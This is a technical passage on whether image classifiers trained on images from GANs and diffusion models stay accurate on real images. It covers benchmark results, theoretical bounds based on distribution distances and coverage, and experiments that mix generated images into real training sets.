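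Classifiers trained on teachers' images were much more accurate than those trained on students' images. A ResNet-50 reached 37.2% accuracy when trained on images from the unguided teacher of FLUX.2-klein, but only 8.4% with images from the released student. Adding more of the student's images hardly helped. Bartkowiak and colleagues then trained a small add-on that makes the student's first step produce a half-finished image like the unguided teacher's, which the unchanged student then completes. This raised accuracy to 34.2%, which suggests that the student had lost most of its useful variety at the start of generation.

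The table lists the results for a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet. Bartkowiak and colleagues used their own training procedure, so small differences between their rows and the others mean little.

| Generator | What it learned from | Top-1 on real images |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet | 42.65% |
| LOGAN (128 × 128 pixels) | ImageNet | 47.86% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | ImageNet | 54.83% |
| CDM | ImageNet | 63.02% |
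| Imagen, fine-tuned | Outside data, then ImageNet | 69.24% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unguided | Outside data | 44.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein teacher, unguided | Outside data | 37.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein student with add-on | Outside data | 34.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein student as released | Outside data | 8.4% |
| None (real images) | | 73.09% |

Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the best generator that Bartkowiak and colleagues tested on all of ImageNet, are only about as accurate as those trained on images from BigGAN-deep. Training a generator on a large outside collection is therefore no substitute for training it on the task's own images. One reason is that a class name can have several meanings. Azizi and colleagues point out that a text-to-image model may draw something quite different from what the ImageNet label refers to.

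The GANs in the table date from 2018 and 2019. Later GANs such as StyleGAN-XL cover more of the data, so classifiers trained on their samples would probably be more accurate, but coverage alone doesn't show how accurate.

In a narrow field, classifiers trained on generated images can come much closer to matching those trained on real ones. *A Foundational EDM2-Based Generative Model for High-Resolution Synthetic Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generated 5,000 scans for each of six classes. A group of classifiers trained only on these scans reached 89.51% on real scans, compared with 92.32% when trained on real scans. With six classes of similar-looking images, the generator has far less variety to reproduce than on ImageNet.

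All these accuracies come from tests on real, labelled images. Tests on generated images could have given very different results. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four current generators to recreate eight ImageNet classes, with descriptions of the real photographs as prompts. Many of the generated images looked photorealistic, but a network could tell them from real ones with high accuracy. The researchers then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with deliberately wrong labels. It did badly on real images, and no check that used only generated images would have revealed this.

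## What guarantees that a classifier's accuracy carries over?

Any guarantee requires a known relationship between p_g and p_data. The simplest is a small total variation distance, which limits how much any classifier's accuracy can change between generated and real data. For images this distance is usually close to its maximum, so researchers have looked for other conditions. Some concern only the differences that a network can detect, and others require the generator to cover all the real data.

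### A bound from total variation distance

Let p_data and p_g be distributions over labelled samples (x, y). A classifier h makes a mistake when h(x) ≠ y. This is an event, and its probabilities under p_data and p_g are the classifier's error rates on real and generated data. No event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance, so

|err_data(h) − err_g(h)| ≤ TV(p_data, p_g).

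*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) states the same inequality for any loss between 0 and M, with the right-hand side multiplied by M.

If the distance is 0.05, for example, a classifier with 3% error on generated data has at most 8% error on real data. This is true of every classifier, however it was trained.

The inequality also limits the harm from choosing a classifier on generated data. From some class of classifiers, let h_g be the best on generated data and h* the best on real data. Then:

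1. err_data(h_g) ≤ err_g(h_g) + TV, by the inequality.
2. err_g(h_g) ≤ err_g(h*), because h_g is the best on generated data.
3. err_g(h*) ≤ err_data(h*) + TV, by the inequality again.

Together these give err_data(h_g) ≤ err_data(h*) + 2 TV, so the excess risk is at most twice the distance. If the distance is 0.05 and the best classifier in the class has 8% error on real data, h_g has at most 18% error on real data.

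The factor of two can't be reduced. Suppose every image shows the same ambiguous digit, which is a 4 in 54.9% of real cases and a 9 in the rest. The generator labels 49.9% of its copies as 4s, so the distance is 0.05. The most accurate classifier on the generated data always answers 9 and is wrong on 54.9% of real images. Always answering 4 would be wrong on only 45.1%, so the excess risk is 9.8 percentage points, just under the limit of 10.

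If a classifier trained on a finite number of generated samples has an error on generated data ε above the lowest possible, its excess risk on real data is at most 2 TV + ε. Drawing more samples reduces ε but leaves the TV distance unchanged. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, observed this when they trained linear classifiers on between 500 and 32,000 samples from four generators, two of them GANs, using data with four input variables. With more samples, the classifiers came closer to the best linear classifier for each generator's data, but a gap to the real-data classifier remained, and its size depended on the generator.

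Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, splits the distance between labelled distributions into two parts, one for the inputs and one for the labelling functions. The excess risk is at most a sampling error, plus twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions, plus twice the average difference between the two labelling functions. Under covariate shift the labelling functions are the same, so the last term is zero.

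A large distance doesn't prove that a classifier will do badly. In the earlier example of two generators at a distance of 0.8 from the data, one gave a nearly perfect classifier and the other could give one that was wrong 40% of the time, and both results are within the bound.

### Detectors show that the distance is large

A detector is a classifier that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Suppose it answers "real" for a share r of real images and "generated" for a share s of generated images. Its balanced accuracy is a = (r + s)/2. The event that it answers "real" has probability r under p_data and 1 − s under p_g. These differ by r + s − 1, so

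TV(p_data, p_g) ≥ 2a − 1.

The detector takes only images as input, but the result also applies to labelled samples, because an event that depends only on the image is also an event for the image-label pair.

| Detector's balanced accuracy | Total variation distance is at least | Excess risk that this distance allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| 52.5% | 0.05 | 10 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 40 points |
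| 75% | 0.5 | 100 points |
| 99% | 0.98 | 196 points |

Once a detector is right 75% of the time, the bound on excess risk is useless, because it is at least 100% and no error rate can exceed that. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 requires knowing that no detector of any kind can be right more than 52.5% of the time. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators did far better than that at detecting a DCGAN's samples.

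An ordinary classifier can also show that the distance is large. Its error rates on real and generated data can't differ by more than the distance, so Kua and Song use the largest difference among their classifiers as an estimated lower bound. In the ImageNet results from the previous section, a classifier trained on real images was 59.1% accurate on real images and 39.5% accurate on SNGAN's images, so the distance is at least about 0.196.

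A detector may succeed by using a difference that doesn't affect the classifier. Suppose a generator reproduces p_data exactly, except that it gives one corner pixel a value that never occurs there in real images. The distance is then 1, the maximum, but a classifier trained on the samples would probably ignore the pixel and work well on real images.

### Replacing total variation with neural net distance

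The proof of the basic bound applied total variation distance to only one kind of event, a classifier's mistakes, so a weaker distance is enough if it covers those events.

Let F be a set of discriminators that receive both image and label, as in Mirza and Osindero's conditional GAN. Suppose that for each classifier h in the class, F contains the function that outputs 1 when h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The average output of this function is the classifier's error rate. The neural net distance d_F that Arora and colleagues defined is the largest gap in average output over all of F, so

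|err_data(h) − err_g(h)| ≤ d_F(p_data, p_g).

The same three steps as before then limit the excess risk to 2 d_F.

The discriminators need to be only slightly larger than the classifier. Write the label as a list y₁, …, y_C with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and let h_c(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class c. The total probability that it gives to wrong classes is

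1 − Σ_c max(0, h_c(x) + y_c − 1).

The term in the sum is h_c(x) for the correct class. It is zero for every other class because h_c(x) is at most 1. A discriminator can therefore compute this loss with a copy of the classifier, one extra neuron per class and an output that adds them up. If the classifier puts all its probability on one class, the average loss is its error rate. Otherwise, the average loss is the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to these probabilities. If the discriminators can only approximate each loss to within η, the limit on excess risk becomes 2 d_F + 4η.

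This can help a lot in the earlier example, where the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the generator produces only a hundred values, from 0.005 to 0.995. Suppose the correct label is "high" above 0.37 and each classifier is a single cut-off. The total variation distance is 1, so the basic bound guarantees nothing. But a cut-off's mistakes all lie between it and 0.37, and the share of the data in any interval differs by at most 0.01 between the two distributions. The excess risk is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.02. The actual excess risk is at most 0.005, because any cut-off that fits the samples lies between 0.365 and 0.375.

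### Why beating one discriminator isn't enough

The neural net distance d_F is the largest gap between a discriminator's average output on real data and on generated data, taken over every discriminator in F. GAN training produces only one discriminator, so the gap it measures is a lower bound on d_F. Guaranteeing that a classifier's accuracy carries over requires an upper bound.

For example, suppose a conditional generator draws perfect digits but swaps the labels of all 4s and 9s. If the trained discriminator ignores the label, its average output is the same on real and generated data. But a classifier trained on the samples would get every real 4 and 9 wrong, about 20% of all digits. Another discriminator with the same architecture could detect the swap by recognising the digit and comparing it with the label.

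Training a new discriminator from scratch after freezing the generator would help, but if it found no gap, the reason could still be that training failed. If the new discriminator succeeds, as it did against the DCGAN, then d_F is also close to 1, and using it instead of total variation distance gains nothing.

Deep networks generally have this problem. The discriminators must be powerful enough to compute the classifiers' losses, and networks that can do this can usually also detect artefacts that don't matter for the task.

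### Bounds from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on existing users' email and given to a new user. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons not to use total variation distance to measure how much the two distributions differ. It can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts events on which no classifier in the class being considered could make a mistake.

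They replaced it with a distance based on disagreements. Take any two classifiers in the class, find how often they disagree on generated inputs and on real ones, and subtract. The largest such difference over all pairs is the distance, which can be written as ½ d_HΔH, where H is the class. For any classifier h in H,

err_data(h) ≤ err_g(h) + λ + ½ d_HΔH.

Here λ is the sum of the real and generated error rates of h*, now defined as the classifier in H for which this sum is lowest. The proof compares h with h*:

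1. On real data, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree on real data at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on generated data.
3. On generated data, whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong (with two classes, exactly one). They therefore disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus how often h* is wrong.

The distance doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. Labels do affect λ, which is large if the generator often labels images differently from similar real ones, because no classifier can then do well on both real and generated images.

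*G2R Bound* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this bound is also too loose for GAN images. Suppose the class contains a detector that outputs 1 for "real" and a classifier that always outputs 0. The two disagree exactly when the detector labels an image real. The distance is then at least 2a − 1, where a is the detector's balanced accuracy. For a deep network, a is close to 1, so 2a − 1 is too.

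Chang and colleagues therefore measured disagreement only between the trained classifier h and h*:

err_data(h) ≤ err_g(h) + λ + |P_g(h ≠ h*) − P_data(h ≠ h*)|.

Suppose h has 4% error on generated images, h* has 3% error on both generated and real images, and the two classifiers disagree on 5% of generated images and 12% of real ones. The bound on h's error on real images is then 4 + (3 + 3) + (12 − 5) = 17%.

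They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the first experiment, they saved a GAN at several points during training, generated 50,000 images from each saved version and trained small classifiers on them. Their bound fell along with the error on real data and was never below it. The bound that uses d_HΔH didn't follow the error on real data, because that distance stayed too large. In the second experiment, they varied the weight given to correct labels in the GAN's loss. With a larger weight, both λ and the error on real data fell.

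However, finding h* requires labelled real images, and anyone who has those can measure the classifier's error on them directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why a classifier lost accuracy than for guaranteeing its accuracy in advance.

### Samples that no feasible test can tell apart

The bounds based on total variation and neural net distance hold for every classifier in a class, including ones that training would never find. Another kind of guarantee treats the learning algorithm as part of a test, and assumes that no polynomial-time test can tell a set of n generated samples from a set of n real ones.

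Take any feasible learner, and consider the following test on a set of n labelled samples that are either all real or all generated:

1. Train a classifier on the set.
2. Give it one fresh real example.
3. Output 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Whether the training set is real or generated, the probability that the test outputs 1 is the learner's expected error on real data after training on that kind of set. If no feasible test's probability of outputting 1 differs by more than ε between real and generated sets, the learner's two expected errors also differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, a learner that averages 8% error after training on real data averages at most 9% after training on generated data.

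This can hold even when p_g is far from p_data. The pseudorandom generator that Chen and colleagues tested can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings, so its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is at least 1 − 2^−150. Yet if the cryptographic assumption holds and the strings are long enough, no feasible learner would do noticeably worse with the generator's strings than with random ones. For classifiers, the three-step test therefore supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that such output is good enough to use.

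Their theorem concerns unlabelled samples. It extends to labelled ones if the same feasible function computes the correct label for both real and generated inputs, because one can build that function into the test. More generally, the argument needs these conditions:

1. Both the learner and the classifier it returns are feasible. A learner with unlimited computing power could list all 2^50 strings and treat them differently from the rest.
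2. The images and their labels are indistinguishable as pairs. Perfect images with swapped labels would fail.
3. The fresh real example is independent of the data that trained the generator. Otherwise the test might measure how well the classifier recognises memorised images.
4. The n samples are indistinguishable as a set. A generator could produce convincing single images but repeat them too often.

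A very strong guarantee for single samples can be enough for the last condition. If we replace the n generated samples in the set with real ones, one at a time, and each replacement changes any test's output by at most ε₁, then all n together change it by at most nε₁. The tests must be able to contain fixed real and generated examples, which polynomial-size circuits can. With a million samples, limiting the total change to 0.01 requires ε₁ to be at most one in 100 million.

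Known image GANs don't meet these conditions. For example, detectors and the birthday test can both distinguish a DCGAN's samples from real images. Trying a few discriminators can't show that a GAN meets the conditions, because the assumption covers every feasible test. But a classifier trained on a GAN's samples may still do well even if the GAN fails a test, because the test may have found an artefact that doesn't affect the classifier.

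### Guarantees from coverage

Even a p_g that differs greatly from the real distribution can be safe if it covers all the real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (October 2026) studies this for two-class tasks, assuming covariate shift. It measures excess error against the best possible classifier of any kind.

The guarantee depends on the density ratio p_data(x)/p_g(x). If a kind of image makes up 1% of the real data and 0.1% of the generated data, its ratio is 10. If the ratio is at most C everywhere, the average of any non-negative quantity over real data is at most C times its average over generated data. This bound applies to a classifier's excess error, which is never negative at any input. With C = 10, an excess error of 0.2 percentage points on generated data means at most 2 points on real data.

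For a network trained on n generated samples, the theorem limits the excess error on generated data to a constant times

√(ε_F + r_n),

where ε_F measures how far the best network in the class is from the true label probabilities, and r_n shrinks as 1/√n. On real data the limit is at most √C times as large and falls at the same rate. If the class contains the true probabilities, ε_F is zero and the limit falls as n^(−1/4). A ratio of 10 then multiplies the limit by about 3.2, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as many generated samples. If the ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average over generated data, the guarantee falls only as n^(−1/8).

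A generator can do well on coverage and badly on total variation distance, or the reverse. The earlier generator whose samples are half noise has a total variation distance of 0.5, which makes the basic bound vacuous, but its density ratio is only 2, so with enough samples and a suitable class of networks the excess error goes to zero. A generator that omits 5% of the real data but is otherwise perfect has a distance of only 0.05, so the basic bound limits the excess risk to 10 percentage points. However, its density ratio is infinite on the omitted part, so the coverage theorem doesn't apply.

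The term ε_F matters because coverage isn't enough if the classifier is too simple. Suppose real inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the correct label is "high" between 4 and 8. The classifier can use only one cut-off and answers "high" above it. On real data the best cut-off is 4, with 20% error. Now suppose half the generated inputs are spread evenly between 8 and 10 and the rest are spread evenly below 8. The density ratio never exceeds 1.6, but the best cut-off on generated data is 10. With that cut-off, the classifier never answers "high" and is wrong on 40% of real data. A classifier with two cut-offs would find 4 and 8 from either data set and make no mistakes.

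Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a bound that depends on three things: how well the generated inputs match the real ones, how well the generator reproduces the relationship between input and label, and whether the class of classifiers can represent that relationship. If the class can represent it, the generated inputs don't need to have the same distribution as the real ones. Xu and colleagues also proved that even weaker conditions are enough to rank two kinds of classifier correctly, if one outperforms the other by a wide enough margin.

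A classifier that can represent the right rule still needs training samples that cover the data distribution. In the earlier example, where the generator produced only numbers from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10, the correct rule was a single cut-off, but the samples gave no information about where between 1 and 9 to put it.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* includes a small experiment on coverage, in which the real data lay on a ring and the generated data filled a disk containing it. Over 100 runs, networks trained on the disk approached the lowest possible error at about the same rate as networks trained on the ring. With few samples, the results of the networks trained on the disk varied much more, because by chance few of the generated points might fall on the ring. The researchers therefore recommend using many more generated samples than one would use real ones.

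Coverage probably fails for most image GANs, because their samples lie on a thin surface that is unlikely to contain all real images. Diffusion models and some other generators may have positive density everywhere, so it is less clear whether coverage fails for them. Even if it holds, the ratio might be enormous, and nobody can verify a limit on it for realistic image data.

### What can go wrong without coverage

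A classifier's error on generated data does not depend on its answers for real data that the generator misses. Theorem 4 of *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* uses a classifier that gives the best answer wherever the generator covers the data and the worst answer everywhere else. If the class contains a network that agrees with this classifier on all but a fraction ε of both real and generated inputs, then that network's error is within ε of the best possible on generated data and within ε of the worst possible on the part of the real data that the generator misses.

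If each input has only one possible label and the generator misses 30% of the real data, a network can be nearly perfect on generated data and wrong on about 30% of real data. If the generator misses everything, the network can be wrong on nearly all real data. Even infinitely many generated samples wouldn't help, because the good and bad classifiers give the same answers on all of them.

This can happen even when the two distributions are extremely close in Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, the real data are 0 and 10, and the generator outputs 0.1 or 10.1. Suppose the smaller number in each pair has the label "low" and the larger has the label "high". A classifier that labels numbers correctly only when their first decimal is 1 would have 0% error on generated data and 100% on real data. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and a smaller shift could make it arbitrarily small without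 removing the problem.

Given a good detector and a good classifier, one can build a classifier that is accurate on generated samples but wrong on real ones, by keeping the good classifier's answer when the detector labels a sample "generated" and reversing it when the detector labels it "real". Conversely, one can use such a classifier as a detector by checking its answer against the correct one and labeling the sample "generated" if they match. A perfect detector exists exactly when the real and generated distributions put all their probability on separate regions.

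This explains why feasible learners can safely train on the pseudorandom generator's strings even though the generator misses almost all the data. Suppose a feasible function computes the correct labels. If a feasible network were right on the generator's strings and wrong on random ones, comparing its answers with the correct labels would give a feasible detector, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. Such a classifier exists as a mathematical function, but no network of practical size can compute it. For images, by contrast, networks of practical size are good detectors of generated samples.

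Theorem 4 shows that a bad classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. In another experiment, the researchers started with identical distributions and gradually moved the generated data away from the real data. When they moved it across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training set and the error on real data rose abruptly to the level of guessing. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error while the worst were no better than guessing. Moving the data along the boundary did much less harm, because both classes stayed in the training set, but results still varied widely between runs.

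### Limits on how fast a classifier can change

The bad classifier has to give different labels to a generated input and a nearby real one. Limiting the slope of the network's score prevents this and restores a guarantee that accuracy carries over.

Let f be the network's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, with a slope of at most L_f. Let f* be the true log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's, with a slope of at most L*. Suppose the network gives the best answer at a generated input x. Its score can't change sign within a distance of |f(x)|/L_f, and the best answer can't change within |f*(x)|/L*. The network is therefore also right at every input closer to x than

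min(|f(x)|/L_f, |f*(x)|/L*).

Theorem 7 draws a ball of this radius around every possible generated input where the network gives the best answer. The excess error on real data is at most the share of real inputs outside all the balls. (The theorem also assumes that no label is completely certain.)

Suppose a network's score at 0.1 is −3, where a negative score means "low", and its slope is never steeper than 4. The score stays negative at every point less than 0.75 away, so the network also labels 0 as "low". For the label at 0 to be "high", the score would have to rise by more than 3 over a distance of 0.1, which requires a slope steeper than 30.

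A second theorem uses the Wasserstein distance directly. If the network fits the generated data perfectly, its excess error on real data is at most √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance and L combines the slope limits of the network and of the true label probabilities. With L = 5, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 10 percentage points requires W to be at most 0.001. The researchers consider this bound very pessimistic and prefer the one based on balls.

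Neither is easy to use for images. The slope of the true log-odds is unknown, and the provable slope limit for an ordinary deep network is usually so large that the balls are tiny. Forcing the network to have a smaller slope may leave it unable to fit the true label probabilities, which increases ε_F.

### A test with current image generators

The ImageNet experiment from the previous section tests whether the worst case is possible with realistic images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* used 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and generated counterparts to them with four models, none of which is a GAN. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each made a counterpart to every photograph, and HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000 because it was expensive to run, for a total of 32,200 generated images.

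The detector was based on V-JEPA, a network trained without ImageNet, and its accuracy was just short of perfect. The deliberately bad classifier learned from real images with reversed labels. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones.

A difference this large means that the total variation distance is close to 1, and so is the neural net distance for any set of discriminators that can compute this network's loss. Any bound that has to hold for all networks of this kind is therefore too loose to be useful for these images, whether it uses total variation distance or a distance based on the networks' own mistakes. The result also suggests that the real and generated images lie in mostly separate regions, because no network could fit both the correct and the reversed labels where the regions overlapped.

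Ordinary training on generated images would almost certainly not produce such a network. The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families in the ordinary way, using only generated images. For each generator, the networks with lower error on held-out generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line through the results accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images (r² = 0.92).

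r² can be high even when the two error rates differ. If every network's error were 20 percentage points higher on real images than on generated ones, r² would be 1. The networks also ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to vision transformers, and a strong correlation is easier to get when some models are much better than others. Generated test images may therefore help rank classifiers, but labelled real images are still needed to measure how accurate the classifiers are.

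The researchers attribute the correlation to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They do not explain why this bias makes the typical result so much better than the worst case.

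## Does adding generated data to real data help?

Anyone who has trained a conditional generator on labelled real images can usually train the classifier on real and generated images together. The real images then cover what the generator misses. With one generated image per real one, the ratio of the real data's density to the mixture's is at most 2, however bad the generator is. It is less clear whether training on the mixture gives a better classifier than training on the real images alone.

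### Where a gain can come from

If the generator learns only from the classifier's own training set, its samples depend on p_data only through those training images. By the data-processing inequality, processing a data set can't add information about its source, so the samples contain no information about p_data that the images lack.

Generated samples can still help if the classifier doesn't make full use of the data. Suppose someone has ten draws from a bell curve and wants to know how often values above 2 occur. Counting the draws can give only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If the draws have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.1, a bell curve fitted to them gives 4.2%. Counting a very large number of samples from the fitted curve gives the same answer. If the true curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the right answer is 2.3%, which is closer to 4.2% than to 0% or 10%. The improvement comes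 from assuming that the data follow a bell curve. If they don't, the fitted curve may do worse than counting the original draws.

An image generator also has built-in assumptions from its architecture and loss. Kua and Song point out that their experiments can't separate the value of these assumptions from that of repeating the training set in another form. Extra samples can also smooth training, because a larger, more varied set is harder to memorise. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, a larger set means more training steps.

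### Generators trained on outside data

A generator that has learned from other images can add knowledge. This may be why samples from Azizi and colleagues' fine-tuned Imagen improved an ImageNet classifier. But the data-processing inequality applies to those other images too, so one should also try training the classifier directly on them.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They took CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and trained it further on either images generated by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 or real images from LAION-2B, the dataset Stable Diffusion had learned from. They found relevant real images by searching for captions that contained a class name, or for images and captions that CLIP rated as similar to it. From both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that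 best matched the class name.

The generated images helped most in recognising models of aircraft. With 139,000 of them, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%, but with the same number of retrieved images it rose to 82.7%. On each of five tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, the generated images sometimes lowered accuracy. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to blur and similar artefacts, and partly to errors in the details that distinguish one class from another.

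Earlier work seemed to show the opposite, because a network trained on Stable Diffusion's images could outperform one trained on all of LAION-2B. Geng and colleagues explain that only the generated images were made for the task. Retrieving a generator's training images isn't always possible, however, because its owner may keep them secret or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. Generated images may then be the only way to use what the generator learned.

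### A bound for mixed training sets

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, studied generators trained only on the classifier's own data. They limit the gap between a classifier's loss on its mixed training set and its expected loss on real data. With α generated samples per real one and a loss between 0 and 1, the limit has three parts, up to constants:

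1. The total variation distance between p_data and p_g, multiplied by α/(1 + α), the share of generated samples in the mixture.
2. Sampling and stability terms, which shrink as the mixture grows. A training method is stable if replacing one training example changes the classifier's loss on any input only slightly.
3. A term for how much the distribution of the generated set changes when one real example changes. It is large for a generator that memorises its training images.

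If the distance between p_g and p_data is 0.2, using one generated sample per real one adds 0.1 to the limit, and using eight adds 0.18. Generated samples also reduce the sampling term, but with n real examples that term starts at about 1/√n, so for 10,000 images it can fall by at most about 0.01. Unless the classifier's training is unstable, generated samples therefore lower the limit only if p_g is extremely close to p_data.

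For GANs, Zheng and colleagues assume that a separate network learns each class and that some such network could reproduce it exactly. Even then, the best bound they had on the distance falls only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while the limit without generated data falls as n^(−1/2). For 10,000 images, these powers are 0.1 and 0.01. They conclude that GAN samples can't help much when real data are plentiful, but can when the training set is small and the classifier overfits. But this argument compares two upper limits, and they haven't shown that either is close to the true value once generated data are included.

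A smaller gap between training loss and loss on new data also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. In one of their simulations, the data come from two bell curves in 100 dimensions, and the generator fits one to each class using ten real examples in total. Adding generated samples made the gap much smaller. But the classifier's weights are just the average of each input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. If each class has five real examples, unlimited generated samples give the same average as the ten real ones, so the classifier doesn't change. Its expected loss, a scaled squared distance, is 45 on the ten real examples and 55 on both new real data and generated samples, so the gap closes because the training loss rises.

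### GAN samples on CIFAR-10

Zheng and colleagues also measured classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10's real test images. They generated training images with a simple conditional GAN (cDCGAN), a much stronger one (StyleGAN2-ADA) and a diffusion model (EDM). They trained each classifier with and without standard augmentation, which randomly shifts each real image by a few pixels and sometimes mirrors it. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained on the 50,000 real images plus the number of generated images shown.

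| Generator | Standard augmentation | None added | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | no | 82.85% | 87.49% | 88.59% | 85.20% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | no | 82.85% | 90.85% | 92.29% | 91.61% |
| EDM | no | 82.85% | 93.29% | 95.29% | 96.64% |
| cDCGAN | yes | 94.69% | 94.43% | 93.86% | 92.63% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | yes | 94.69% | 94.74% | 95.04% | 94.28% |
| EDM | yes | 94.69% | 96.09% | 96.87% | 97.74% |

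Without standard augmentation (shifting and mirroring the real images), adding samples from either GAN raised the classifier's accuracy a lot, even though cDCGAN's images were poor. But standard augmentation raised it more than either GAN did. When the classifier was already trained with standard augmentation, adding cDCGAN's samples lowered its accuracy, and adding StyleGAN2-ADA's raised it by at most 0.35 percentage points, or 35 of the 10,000 test images. That was the best result from five amounts of generated data, compared on those same test images.

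The classifier therefore got mostly the same benefit from the two GANs' samples as it would from mirroring and shifting. EDM's samples added three points on top of standard augmentation, so generated data can provide a further benefit. The experiment is only indirect evidence about small training sets, because Zheng and colleagues used standard augmentation to imitate a larger training set instead of varying the number of real images.

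### A broader test without GANs

Kua and Song tested a wider range of conditions. They used six data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and two medical sets, one of skin lesions and one of blood cells. Their four generators were a variational autoencoder, which decodes images from random codes, two diffusion models, and a flow-matching model, which learns how to move noise gradually towards images. They trained each generator only on the classifier's training set. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, and two transformers, ViT and Swin-T. The mixing ratio, the number of generated images per real one, ranged from 0.2 to 8.

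Adding generated data raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The table compares training on real data alone with training on a mixture of eight images from the diffusion model DDPM for every real image.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, real only | CIFAR-10, mixture | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52% | 91.94% | 41.92% | 65.71% |
| ViT | 85.44% | 93.31% | 58.69% | 73.09% |
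| Swin-T | 87.67% | 93.41% | 58.66% | 72.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.85% | 94.74% | 76.66% | 77.11% |

The classifiers that did worst on real data gained the most from adding generated data. But on both data sets, ResNet-18 trained on real images alone beat the other three classifiers with any amount of generated data, so choosing a better classifier helped more than adding generated data.

On the skin lesions, DDPM's samples lowered ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 74.13% to 69.33% at a ratio of 8, while samples from the other diffusion model raised ResNet-18's from 78.35% to 82.83%. These results are harder to interpret because 67% of the real lesions belong to one class, while the generated sets contained equal numbers of each class.

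Kua and Song extended Zheng and colleagues' bound to excess risk. Their version also implies that adding data can't reduce a classifier's error by more than the excess risk it has when trained on real data alone, so a nearly optimal classifier has little to gain. This limit alone doesn't explain ResNet-18's small gain on CIFAR-100, where it still misclassified 23% of images. The bound is too loose to predict gains. After Kua and Song set aside some images for validation, CIFAR-10 had 45,000 real training images, so 1/√n was about 0.005. They estimated DDPM's total variation distance from the data at 0.10 or more. Because this distance is much larger than 1/√n, the bound suggests that DDPM's samples shouldn't help, but they raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy by nine points.

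Some of the largest gains came from longer training, since a ratio of 8 means nine times as many steps. Kua and Song therefore ran a comparison that replaced the generated images with randomly transformed copies of real ones, keeping the number of images and steps the same. They report that this ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains. At a ratio of 1, it was the best option for all four classifiers on MNIST, but on the full CIFAR sets it was best only for ResNet-18 and trailed the diffusion and flow-matching models with the other three.

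They also trained on only a fifth of the real images, adding one generated image per real one. On CIFAR-10, samples from the second diffusion model raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy by 10 points in this setting, compared with 4 on the full set. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only 2.4 points with a fifth of the data, compared with 9.5 with all of it. A small training set makes extra data more useful but also makes the generator worse, because it has less to learn from, and its samples were further from the real data in this setting.

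None of the four generators was a GAN, so we can't conclude from these accuracies that adding GAN samples never helps, or that it would help as much as adding the diffusion models' samples did. The ceiling applies to GANs too, because its proof doesn't depend on where the added data come from. Any gain from GAN samples would also need to be compared with the gain from ordinary augmentation.

### GANs on ImageNet and on liver scans

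Ravuri and Vinyals, in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, also added generated images to the real ImageNet training set, in amounts of 25%, 50% and 100% of its size. A classifier trained on the real images alone had a top-5 accuracy of 92.97%. Adding BigGAN-deep samples made at some of the lowest truncation settings, which give realistic but very similar images, raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding any of the other generated images lowered it.

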